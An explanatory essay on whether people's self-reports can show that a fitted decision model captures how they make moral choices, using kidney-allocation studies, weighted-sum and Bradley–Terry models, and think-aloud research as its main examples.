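# Can people's self-reports show that a model captures how they make moral decisions?

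## What does it mean for a model to capture how someone decides?

A decision model is a mathematical rule, fitted to a person's past choices, that predicts the person's next choice. Psychologists and economists have long built such models for purchases and gambles. More recently, computer scientists have built them for moral choices, such as whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, how a charity should distribute donated food, or which patient should receive a kidney. The usual aim is an AI system that decides, or advises, as the people it learned from would. Some researchers also want the model to reach its answer the way the person does, and one proposed check is to ask the person whether it does.

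Kidney allocation is a convenient test case because donors are scarce, somebody has to choose, and a few facts describe each patient. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online volunteers a long series of fictional pairs and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The answers split almost evenly, with 52.9% for A and 47.1% for B.

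### From choices to a model

Each session contained 60 pairs, and volunteers could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, so one person could make up to 600 choices. The standard way to model these choices assumes that the person scores each patient. Each feature has an attribute weight, a number for how much that feature counts. A patient's score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. With invented weights, the pair above is scored as follows.

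| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.1 per year | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 0.9 each | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.2 per year | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Weekly working hours | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Obesity level | 0 | underweight | 0 | obese | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.9** | | **2.6** |

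Patient A leads by 0.3 points. People waver over close calls, so the model converts the lead into a probability, using the logistic formula:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.3 gives 57%, and a lead of 3 would give 95%. If A had waited only three years, as B has, A would trail by 0.1 and the probability would drop to 47.5%.

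Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and they often write it another way. Each option gets a positive strength *p*, and the chance that *a* beats *b* is *p*ₐ / (*p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ). The two versions are equivalent, because setting each strength to e raised to the option's score and dividing top and bottom by *p*ₐ gives the logistic formula. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), an early kidney study, used the version with strengths. It gives a small example in which 100 people compare each pair of three patients. They prefer *a* to *b* 63 times, *a* to *c* 72 times and *b* to *c* 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59. Even in this small example, the model compresses what people chose. Only the ratios between strengths matter,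 so two free numbers have to reproduce three observations, and the match is close but inexact.

Freedman and colleagues pooled 8,092 choices from 289 people into one set of scores for everybody. Capturing how an individual decides requires a separate model for each person, so Boerstler and colleagues fitted individual models. Fitting runs the calculation above in reverse. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. Researchers can hold some choices back from the fitting and test whether the model predicts them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) did this with the same kidney data in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They trained plain logistic models on 70% of each person's choices, and the models correctly predicted about nine in ten of the remaining choices.

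That is a good score, but the search only adjusts the sizes of the weights, so it will return a best set of weights even for someone who doesn't decide by weighting factors and adding them up. Boerstler and colleagues say that the best-fitting model may not be the one the participant uses.

### Prediction, considerations and steps

"The model captures how she decides" can therefore mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

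The weakest claim is that the model predicts a person's choices. A model can do this even if it uses none of the facts the person considers. If younger patients nearly always gain more years from a transplant, a model that uses only patients' ages will accurately predict the choices of someone who considers only years gained.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the same considerations she does, so that the features that affect its score are the ones that affect her decisions, and it weights them roughly as she does. This claim is false of the age model.

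The strongest claim is that the model combines those considerations by the same steps as the person. Psychologists call the way a person turns several features into one choice a combination rule. One such rule is to add up weighted points. Another is to go down a list of features in order. For example, a woman might give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, look at dependents only if the waiting times are equal, and look at years gained only if the dependents are equal too. In most cases she looks only at waiting time. Her rule is a heuristic, a combination rule that ignores part of the information to make the choice simpler.

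An adding model can still match all her choices. In the second of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, the one with the pair described above, waiting times were 1, 3, 5 or 7 years, patients had up to three dependents, and the gain was at most 25 years of life. The model could give 6 points for each year of waiting, 3 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life gained. Any difference in waiting time is then worth at least 12 points, more than the 11.5 that dependents and life-years can contribute together. One extra dependent is worth 3 points, more than the 2.5 from the largest possible advantage in years gained. The patient she would pick therefore always scores higher. The model predicts her choices and ranks her considerations correctly, but it performs a calculation that she does not.

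Process fidelity is the degree to which a decision model reaches its answer by the same steps as the person, so only the strongest claim amounts to full process fidelity. Cognitive psychology has a similar idea. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, reserve the name "process model" for models that describe how information changes between input and output, at a stated level of abstraction. For a kidney model, the relevant level is roughly that of the instructions a person could give a colleague, rather than that of neurons. Such instructions might be "check this first", "ignore that" or "count these up".

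A model can also capture how someone decides more or less closely. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, a June 2026 paper on automated theory-building, scores pairs of models from 0 to 1 on how similar their decision rules are. To score 1, two models must make the same choices "for the same reason", while a recognisable variant scores 0.5. The scoring ignores the values of the weights, so two people who both add up points share a mechanism even if one cares mostly about dependents and the other mostly about waiting time. That is too lenient for a model of one particular person, because a model that ranks her considerations wrongly is wrong about how she decides.

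### Why anyone wants the steps to match

For many purposes, a model doesn't need to capture how someone decides. Cousins and colleagues, who favour faithful models, grant that a recommender system may only have to predict. Freedman and colleagues used patients' scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, and in their simulations the exact scores made little difference as long as the patients' order stayed the same. The argument for process fidelity therefore has to come from uses where correct predictions on familiar cases are not enough.

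New cases are the most practical of these. Suppose a man considers only whether a patient has any dependents, and nearly every patient in his record had none or one. A model that adds 0.9 points per dependent fits his choices exactly. Then a patient with five dependents arrives. The model adds 4.5 points, as much as it would for 45 extra years of life, while the man gives this patient no more credit than one with a single dependent. Testing on held-back choices would not reveal this error, because those choices involve the same range of patients as the training data. This risk is partly why Cousins and colleagues propose two-stage kidney models, which allow for thresholds of this kind.

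How a model reaches its decisions also matters for justifying them. A patient passed over for a kidney can ask why. If the model stands in for a doctor or a committee but reached the answer by another route, its explanation gives a reason that none of them held. Cousins and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions by Gabriel Lima and colleagues as evidence that people expect an AI to justify its moral decisions much as a human would. In the interviews that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues report in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". How much this matters depends on the setting. A hospital could also justify a rule by its merits, whether or not the rule resembles how anyone thinks.

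The third reason, which leads to self-reports, is that there is no correct answer to check the model against. A rain forecast can be checked the next day, but no later event reveals who should have had the kidney. The model can only be compared with the person's own choices, and those vary. Boerstler and colleagues repeated some pairs many times, and on the pair described above the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. When the model and the person disagree, the model may have misread the person or the person may have made a mistake, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone. Cousins and colleagues conclude that in domains without a "ground truth", validating a model requires the user to understand and evaluate its decision process. They add that studies of whether users can do so are still to come.

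### Four things a person can report

"Ask the person" covers several different procedures, and what each one yields is a report of something different.

In a think-aloud report, a person says what passes through their mind while deciding, such as "ten years against twenty... but this one has somebody to look after." The researcher asks for the thoughts and not for an explanation of them, so the speaker does not need a theory of how they decide. The researcher has to infer the combination rule from these fragments, which do not include steps that never reach awareness.

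A retrospective report is what a person says after choosing, in reply to a question such as "Why did you choose A?" It combines what the person remembers with what they conclude from it. It usually takes the form of a reason, and that reason can be a good one for choosing A even if it played no part in the choice.

People can rate attribute weights by reporting how much each feature mattered, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings describe a general policy across many choices, and a researcher can compare them directly with the fitted weights. They are evidence about whether the model uses the right considerations, but they provide very little evidence about the steps people follow. For example, the woman with the list and a person who adds up points could both put waiting time first, dependents second and years gained third.

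An endorsement is a person's statement that a model, or a summary of it, describes how they decide. To make one, the person compares a description somebody else has produced with their own idea of how they decide. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues obtained something close to an endorsement in 2019 with *WeBuildAI*, a framework in which the people affected by an algorithm build models that then vote on their behalf. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. That is encouraging for voting by proxy, but a model can represent someone's beliefs about what matters without following the steps by which that person chooses.

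People who say a model describes them may also be thinking of how they would ideally decide rather than how they do. Cousins and colleagues ask whether models like theirs match the process people actually use or an idealised version of it, the one they would follow without fatigue and other constraints. They see virtues in both. But an endorsement supports a claim of process fidelity only if the person means the process they actually use.

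### The case for asking

Put as an argument, the case for using self-reports to validate a decision model rests on four premises:

1. People know how they decide.
2. They report it truthfully.
3. They can recognise it in a model.
4. Recognition would fail if the model were wrong.

If all four hold, a person's "yes, that is how I decide" is strong evidence of process fidelity, and a "no" is a good reason to reexamine the model.

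The four kinds of report depend on these premises to different degrees. Ratings and retrospective reports require the first two, and the researcher then compares the report with the model. Think-aloud reports require less, since speakers need to know only what they are thinking, not how those thoughts produce a choice. Endorsement requires all the premises, because the person makes the comparison.

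Each premise can also fail in its own way. People may know only part of how they decide. For example, a man may be right that years of life matter most to him but not know whether he adds up all the considerations or goes through them in order. People can also be truthful and still give a false account of what caused their judgment, which psychologists call confabulation. Whether people recognize themselves in a model depends on how it is presented. Few can do so from a column of coefficients, and a more readable summary may leave out the step that is wrong.

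The last premise is separate from the third, though it is easy to overlook because the third seems to include it. A person might reliably recognise a correct model and just as readily accept an incorrect one described using the same features and in the same sensible tone. That person would say "yes" to whichever model the researcher showed, so the answer would not be evidence for either.

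## Why does accurate prediction not reveal the process?

Suppose a researcher compares two rules for how a woman allocates kidneys. Rule A gives a patient 1 point for each dependent plus 0.25 for each year of life gained. Rule B gives 1 point for having any number of dependents, plus the same 0.25 per year. If every patient she chose between had at most one dependent, the two rules give every patient the same score. They therefore predict the same choice in every pair, with the same probability, and more answers about patients with at most one dependent would not distinguish the rules.

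Then two new patients arrive. X has 3 dependents and would gain 4 years. Y has 1 dependent and would gain 8 years.

| | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | X |
| Rule B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Y |

With the logistic formula, rule A predicts a 73% chance that X gets the kidney, and rule B predicts 27%. Pairs like this, on which rival decision models predict different answers, are called diagnostic pairs, and the woman's record contains none.

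A wider range of patients can still leave the two rules hard to tell apart. In the first of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, patients had 0, 1 or 2 dependents and would gain 1, 2 or 3 decades of life. If patients are compared on those two features alone, the one who gains more decades wins under both rules, because a decade is worth 2.5 points, more than two dependents can add. The rules differ only when both patients gain the same number of decades and one has two dependents while the other has one. That happens in 2 of every 27 random pairs, and even then rule B produces a tie rather than the opposite answer. Somebody who followed rule B and tossed a coin for ties would contradict rule A in fewer than 4% of pairs.

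Sometimes observing more of a person's choices would not reveal how they make them. Economists say that a model is not identified when several versions of it fit the data. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that three well-known models of imperfectly rational choice are not identified. Even if a researcher observes a person's choice from every possible menu, more than one version of each model can generally explain those choices. Some economists have therefore proposed using evidence other than choices.

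Features that people ignore pose a similar problem. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, a study of surveys that ask people to choose between states of health, gives two reasons why someone might ignore a feature. It may not matter to them, or they may drop it to make a complicated choice easier. The fitted weight is near zero in both cases, but someone who drops a feature to make the choice easier still cares about it, and might well use it in a simpler survey.

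### Why simple sums predict so well

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone modelled kidney allocation. To study how clinicians turn test scores and symptoms into a judgment, Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to the judgments of individual people. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum had a correlation of .948 with the judge's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. When the judge repeated the ratings some days later, their reliability was only .876.

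Hoffman nevertheless warned that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had discovered the mental process. He gave the example of two formulas. One adds two numbers, X + Y. The other adds their squares and twice their product, then takes the square root, √(X² + Y² + 2XY). The two formulas always give the same answer for positive numbers, so no diagnostic pair exists, which makes this case harder than that of rules A and B. A researcher would need some other kind of evidence to tell which formula a judge was using.

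Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, which the chemical formula does not show. Likewise, a paramorphic representation of a judge is a formula that accounts for the judgments but does not show how the judge reached them. Hoffman accepted this because he thought a scientific model needs to predict and to yield testable consequences, but need not resemble anything inside the judge. Someone who wants process fidelity cannot take this view.

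One of Hoffman's cases shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. A counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said in an interview that he looked for patterns, that extreme scores counted for more, and that certain scores mattered only in pairs. Hoffman built a model to match this description, and its correlation with D's ratings was .88, compared with .91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he called it reckless to generalise from a single judge. But D may also have described his patterns correctly, and the weighted sum may have approximated them closely enough to predict his ratings better than Hoffman's model did.

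Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained that weighted sums approximate other rules well whenever a higher value on a feature points in the same direction regardless of the other features. In one experiment he cites, the experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products. No feature enters that rule on its own, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features had a correlation of .97 with the true values. Most people who consider years of life gained or dependents will count more of them in a patient's favour, so a weighted sum should predict their choices well under almost any sensible rule.

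The weights need not be right either. In one of the comparisons that Dawes collected, students in Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the actual grades. Weighted sums fitted to the students' predictions reached .50, sums with random weights of the correct sign reached .51, and sums with equal weights reached .60. These figures show that very different weights can produce similar output, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". They don't show that a judge's weights can't be discovered, because they measure how well the sums predicted grades, not how well they predicted what a judge would say.

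His simplest example is that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80 when X and Y are unrelated. One person might care twice as much about waiting time as about years gained, while another has the reverse priorities. If the two features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the two people will pick the same patient in about 80% of pairs. A model of the first person would therefore predict the second person's choices fairly well.

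Fitted weights can also mislead when features are correlated. In an example from Hoffman, one feature correlates .40 with the judgments and a second doesn't correlate with them at all, but the two features correlate .707 with each other. The best-fitting formula gives the second feature a sizeable negative weight, −.566, even if the judge never saw it. The kidney studies largely avoid this problem by drawing patients' features at random, but a model fitted to hospital records would be exposed to it.

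### A model designed to follow the process

Cousins and colleagues tried to capture the process as well as predict the choice by changing the rules available to the computer. Their model has two stages. First, an editing rule transforms each feature. It might discard the feature, leave it unchanged, reduce it to "any or none", or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. Then an aggregation rule combines the edited features into a choice. It might add them up, count how many favour each patient, or go by the most prominent feature on which the patients differ. Rules A and B have the same aggregation rule and differ only in the editing rule for dependents.

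The researchers support this structure with five axioms, which are conditions on how a person's choices hang together:

1. The order of presentation makes no difference. Swapping the patients' positions leaves each one's chance of getting the kidney unchanged.
2. Comparisons form chains. The chance of choosing J over K and the chance of choosing K over L together determine the chance of choosing J over L.
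3. Every degree of confidence is possible. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the first would win with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that the proofs need.
4. Features act separately. If we know the effect of changing a patient's waiting time and the effect of changing their dependents, we can work out the effect of changing both.
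5. Features act separately within a context. This relaxes the fourth axiom by letting certain features alter how the others count. For instance, years gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues prove that if a person's choices satisfy the first four axioms, they must fit a particular form. Each feature passes through its own editing rule, and the results are added to give each patient a score. An S-shaped curve, such as the logistic, then converts the difference between two patients' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, the editing rules may also depend on the context.

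Proving that a person's choices fit this form does not prove that the person goes through its stages. For example, if the list of possible patients is finite, the first axiom alone guarantees that some formula based on the difference between two scores will reproduce the choices. The proof gives each patient a different power of 2 as a score, such as 2, 4 or 8. The difference between two scores then identifies the patients involved (a gap of 6 can only be 8 minus 2), and the formula looks up the choice for that pair, which is not how anyone decides. The remaining axioms rule out this sort of trick, but they constrain only the pattern of choices, not the steps behind it.

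The fitting procedure also learns only the editing rules from the person's choices. The researchers fix the aggregation rule in advance, and in their experiments it is always a sum. The method could therefore detect that someone treats dependents as a yes-or-no matter, but not that she works down a list and stops at the first difference. It would instead fit her choices with a sum whose weights fall steeply enough to imitate the list.

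Cousins and colleagues regard the first three axioms as properties that many people would want their choices to have, and they expect the last two to hold for only some people. They write that the axioms together characterise a person's unconstrained, "ideal" process. Real people sometimes violate the first two. Describing an unconstrained process is in some tension with the paper's aim of capturing heuristics, because people often use heuristics when time and attention are short.

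### The accuracy figures

To test the approach, Cousins and colleagues used the choices from both studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They removed the repeated pairs and the sessions in which people failed attention checks. That left 15 participants with about 383 answers each in Study One, and 40 participants with about 330 each in Study Two. They also simulated five deciders with known rules, each making 1,000 choices. They repeated the 70–30 split between training and test choices 20 times for every decider. The table gives the average share of test choices that each type of model predicted correctly, for six of the twelve models they compared.

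| Model | How it reaches an answer | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | edits each feature, then adds | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic regression | adds weighted features | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Drift-diffusion | accumulates noisy evidence up to a threshold | .89 | .88 | not run |
| Neural network | passes features through two layers of ten units | .89 | .86 | .87 |
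| Random forest | takes a vote among 100 decision trees | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Decision tree | asks a series of yes-or-no questions | .83 | .79 | .82 |

The two-stage model predicts real people's choices as accurately as plain logistic regression in one study and leads by .01 in the other. That lead amounts to about one choice per participant, since each has about 100 test choices in Study Two. Accuracies also varied between participants, with a standard deviation of .05 or .06. The researchers fairly conclude that their model predicts as well as the alternatives or better, but a tie in accuracy is no evidence that one model is closer to how the participants decide. The more important result here is in the second column, where four models that perform quite different calculations come within .01 of one another in Study One. They cannot all describe how the participants decided, and perhaps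 none of them does.

The case for the two-stage model on real data therefore depends on what its editing rules look like. The researchers' main example is participant P4. The fitted model suggests that P4 mostly ignored past crimes, considered years gained only for patients without dependents, and cared far more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two. The model's accuracy was .78, compared with .76 for logistic regression and .70 for a decision tree.

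This description is believable and more informative than a list of weights, but it is hard to confirm. The gap of .02 is smaller than the variation between random splits, which was .04 to .05. And because patients in Study One had 0, 1 or 2 dependents, the editing rule for dependents has only two steps, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. A large first step and a small second one could come from a threshold, or from giving each additional dependent less weight than the last. These two rules would give different results for a patient with five dependents, but P4 never saw such a patient.

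### What the simulated deciders can show

With a simulated decider, the researchers can compare the fitted model with the rule that produced the choices. The first simulated decider, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference between the two scores and picks the patient who is ahead. Because of the noise, DM1 picks a patient with a one-point lead only 84% of the time, so even someone who knew its rule could not predict its choices perfectly.

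The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. Its editing rule for dependents jumped between none and one, and its rule for waiting time rose after six years. Logistic regression cannot represent a threshold, so it missed both, but it still predicted 74% of choices correctly, compared with 76% for the two-stage model. Here we know that logistic regression is wrong about the process and that the two-stage model is much closer. With real participants, such a small difference in accuracy would be easy to overlook.

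The fifth decider, DM5, counts how many features favour each patient and picks the patient with the higher count. It is the only one of the five on which the two-stage model failed to beat the alternatives that Cousins and colleagues plotted. A likely reason is that counting can go in circles. Consider three patients with the same criminal record:

| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Years waiting |
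|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| K | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 5 | 4 |

K beats J on dependents and years gained. L beats K on dependents and waiting time. J beats L on years gained and waiting time. No method that scores patients one at a time and picks the higher score can reproduce this, because K's score would have to be higher than J's, J's higher than L's, and L's higher than K's. DM5 breaks the second axiom, and so would a real person who counts in this way. The two-stage model would misdescribe that person.

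Simulations can thus show whether a method finds a rule of a given type when someone really uses it, but not whether any participant does. We don't know which rule a real participant uses, so a fitted threshold might be the person's own or might be the closest that this type of model can come to something else. Cousins and colleagues took the simulated rules from interviews in which people described how they allocate kidneys, so the belief that such rules are realistic already depends partly on self-reports. They also call for user studies.

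### When people do not answer as the model assumes

A model with the wrong process can do harm when someone treats its fitted weights as the person's values. Those weights depend on an assumption about how people answer comparisons, usually the Bradley–Terry formula. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when that assumption is false.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a person's choices returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to their choice probabilities, with each pair counted in proportion to how often the researcher asked about it. If the person answers as the model assumes, the mix of pairs makes no difference given enough data. Otherwise, the fitted weights depend partly on which pairs the researcher asked about and how often.

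If a researcher fits a weight per dependent, as in rule A, to the choices of a man who follows rule B with logistic noise, the weight depends on which patients the researcher asks about, even though the man's values stay the same. Suppose all the patients gain equal years. If the researcher asks only about patients with no dependents against patients with one, the man picks the patient with one 73% of the time and the fitted weight is 1. If the researcher asks only about patients with one dependent against patients with three, he picks each equally often and the weight is 0. An even mixture of the two questions gives a weight of about 0.19.

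The way people handle hard cases can also distort the fitted weights. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who care about five features to different degrees and are sometimes undecided, either because strong considerations pull both ways or because little is at stake. When undecided, they still had to choose. Some chose at random, some went by their most important feature that clearly favoured one side, and some picked the candidate who most resembled themselves. Flanigan and Si then fitted the weights as if every answer followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

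Across these three habits, the error in the fitted weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Coin-tossing did not shift the weights in any consistent direction. Falling back on the most important feature inflated its weight by an average of 0.13, where the true weights added up to 1. A researcher would conclude that these people were more single-minded than they are. Favouring similar candidates shifted the weights towards the person's own characteristics, so a researcher would mistake a bias that operated only in hard cases for one of the person's values.

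The distorted weights mostly had a small effect on decisions. The average loss was between 0.5% and 2.6% of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. This is Dawes's flat maximum again, so the problem would hardly show up in a test of average accuracy. On the single worst decision, however, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the largest difference possible.

These results come from simulations, and the size of the errors depends on how often Flanigan and Si made the simulated people undecided. There is some evidence that indecision is common in real people. Flanigan and Si coded transcripts of 20 of Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation. Each participant talked through three choices, and in 18 of the 20 interviews the participant showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort at having to choose.

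Letting people say they are undecided seems to help in estimating their weights. In one set of simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions with this option. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The comparison assumes that people report indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to save effort.

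Flanigan and Si also describe values that pairwise choices cannot reveal. Imagine a woman who mainly wants kidneys to be shared equally between two groups of patients, and who slightly prefers the group that includes her family. Whether equality favours one group in a given case depends on who received the other kidneys, and a question about a single pair doesn't include that information. If she gives equal consideration to all the ways the other cases might turn out, her concern for equality cancels out and only the slight preference affects her answers. A model could fit those answers perfectly by treating family as all she cares about. If it were used to allocate kidneys, it would give every one to her family's group, which by her own standards is close to the worst policy available. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can recover the weight she gives to equality.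 They propose asking people to state their priorities in words and using the answers to interpret their choices.

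## What does thinking aloud reveal about a moral decision?

What people say while choosing is another kind of verbal evidence, besides the priorities they state, and it might distinguish people whose choices look alike. Suppose a man uses a weighted sum that happens to pick the same patients as the woman who works down a list that begins with waiting time. While deciding, she might say, "Five years, three years... A." He might say, "Two more years of waiting, but ten fewer years of life... still A." Remarks like these might let a listener distinguish the two, which fitting a model to their choices cannot do.

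### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The main theory of when researchers can rely on what people say while thinking aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). It treats speech as behaviour that needs explaining, like reaction times or eye movements. Researchers ask what sort of process would have led someone to say those words at that moment, so they don't have to assume that speakers understand their own minds.

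The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to and can report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 × 45, and can say them aloud. But a person adding 3 and 4 just retrieves 7, so they have no steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon then distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much extra work the speaking requires:

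- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says it. "Ten years... twenty" is an example.
- At Level 2, the person has to find words for something else, such as a mental picture of a patient's child. This takes time, but the person is still attending to the same thing.
- At Level 3, the person has to select, infer or explain. "I chose A because a dependent matters more to me than ten years" belongs here, unless the speaker had already thought it while choosing.

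The theory predicts that speaking at the first two levels may slow people down but will not change the course of their thinking. Speaking at Level 3 can change it, because explaining their thoughts leads people to consider information they otherwise would not have.

The wording of the instructions therefore matters. Ericsson and Simon observe that transcripts generally contain no motives or reasons unless the instructions request them, so if a transcript is full of "because", the person may have been explaining her choice rather than reporting her thoughts. But someone making a moral choice may silently argue with herself over whom to save, and then the "because" is part of the thought.

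Follow-up questions can also be leading. If a researcher asks, "Did you treat dependents as a yes-or-no matter?", a participant could say yes without remembering anything about her decision. "How did you treat dependents?" is less leading. By Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, the best evidence is an unprompted remark such as "One kid, two kids, same thing."

General questions after a long session, such as "How did you make these decisions?", are even worse. Participants may generalise from a few cases they remember, or rely on their ideas about how people should decide. The latter is especially tempting in a moral task, because most people already have such ideas.

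### Does speaking change the choice?

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested whether speaking during a task changes how well people do it. The studies compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Both kinds of speaking tended to make people slower. A later review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, accepts that the two affect performance differently but notes some evidence that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the task.

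Older experiments suggest that searching for reasons, rather than saying them aloud, improves problem solving. In a study by Gagné and Smith that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who had to state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment with a group that gave its reasons silently, and that group improved just as much.

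A study that finds no effect of thinking aloud doesn't establish that there is none. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that showing a method is harmless requires an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter. In their study, 28 learners of English thought aloud while reading short texts and 46 read in silence. Thinking aloud didn't affect comprehension, but it slightly improved recognition of invented words in the texts.

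The largest recent comparison also leaves some doubt about whether thinking aloud affects performance. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 640 people who thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, with 60 who were not asked to speak. On the same problems, the silent group solved 53% and the speakers 49%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .067). Speakers also took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not make people switch to a different way of solving them.

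None of this transfers directly to kidney allocation, because "performance" here means correct answers, and a moral choice has no answer key. Two groups could also score equally well using different methods, just as a model can predict people's choices without deciding the way they do, so comparing the groups' steps is more informative. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Newell and Simon in which seven people thought aloud while working on logic proofs and 64 worked silently. Both groups tried essentially the same steps about equally often, including the same dead ends.

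The study closest to the kidney problem suggests the opposite, though it tested explanation rather than thinking aloud. Baranowski, whom Ericsson and Simon also cite, had psychologists make two series of clinical judgments. In the second series, one group had to explain its judgments aloud while the experimenter pressed for more detail. Weighted sums fitted to one series matched the other less well in that group than in a silent group, possibly because explaining had changed the psychologists' weights. Explaining also made them two or three times slower.

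If the same happens with kidneys, people who explain each choice use somewhat different weights than they would in a silent survey. Their explanations could then be accurate but describe a different process from the one they used in the survey. A fairly simple experiment could check this. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to choose in silence, think aloud or give reasons, show everyone the same pairs, and compare the groups' choices and fitted weights.

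### What speakers leave out

Even a perfect think-aloud report covers only what the person attended to. Recognition and retrieval from memory produce a result without steps that the person could report. If a participant sees "one child" and immediately feels that A should have the kidney, the transcript may contain only "A".

Practice widens the gaps in what people can report, because the steps of a repeated task become automatic and drop out of short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon discuss an experiment by Rees and Israel in which people solved a long series of anagrams that were all scrambled in the same way. When an anagram had several solutions, people favoured the one that fitted the pattern, yet they didn't report noticing any pattern. Studies of moral choice may face the same problem. Boerstler and colleagues collected up to 600 decisions from each volunteer, which helps in estimating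 weights, but by the five-hundredth decision a volunteer may have little left to report. The useful transcripts would probably come from the early sessions.

People also tend to fall silent when a problem gets difficult, which is when a researcher most wants to hear from them. They may also hold back thoughts that sound bad. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, warns that doctors who think aloud to a researcher over the telephone may give more socially desirable answers. Someone inclined to pass over obese patients has an even stronger motive to hide it.

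These omissions affect some combination rules more than others. Someone who adds up points should mention several features and weigh them against one another, so her transcript can provide evidence of a trade-off. Someone who stops at the first difference should say nothing about the remaining features, but someone who took them in at a glance would also say nothing about them. Thinking aloud is therefore better at showing that a person considered something than that she ignored it.

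### How a transcript becomes evidence

To use a transcript as a test, researchers first cut it into segments of roughly one thought each, then assign each segment a code from a list they wrote in advance. Here is an invented example for the pair at the start, in which A has an elderly dependent and B would gain ten more years.

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "Ten years, twenty years." | reads years gained |
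| "That's a lot more for B." | compares patients on one feature |
| "But A's got somebody to look after." | sets one feature against another |
| "Waiting... five and three, whatever." | dismisses a small difference |
| "A, then." | states a choice |

The third segment is hard to reconcile with a strict list headed by years gained, because the speaker had already found a large difference in years and kept deliberating. But it doesn't show that she added points, since she might have decided that any dependent outranks any number of years.

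At least two people should code the transcripts independently, without knowing which decision model best fits the participant's choices. A rater who knows that a weighted sum predicted 90% of a participant's choices will find it easy to interpret that person's remarks as evidence of adding. Researchers can also delete the final choice from the raters' copies so that it doesn't influence how they code the rest.

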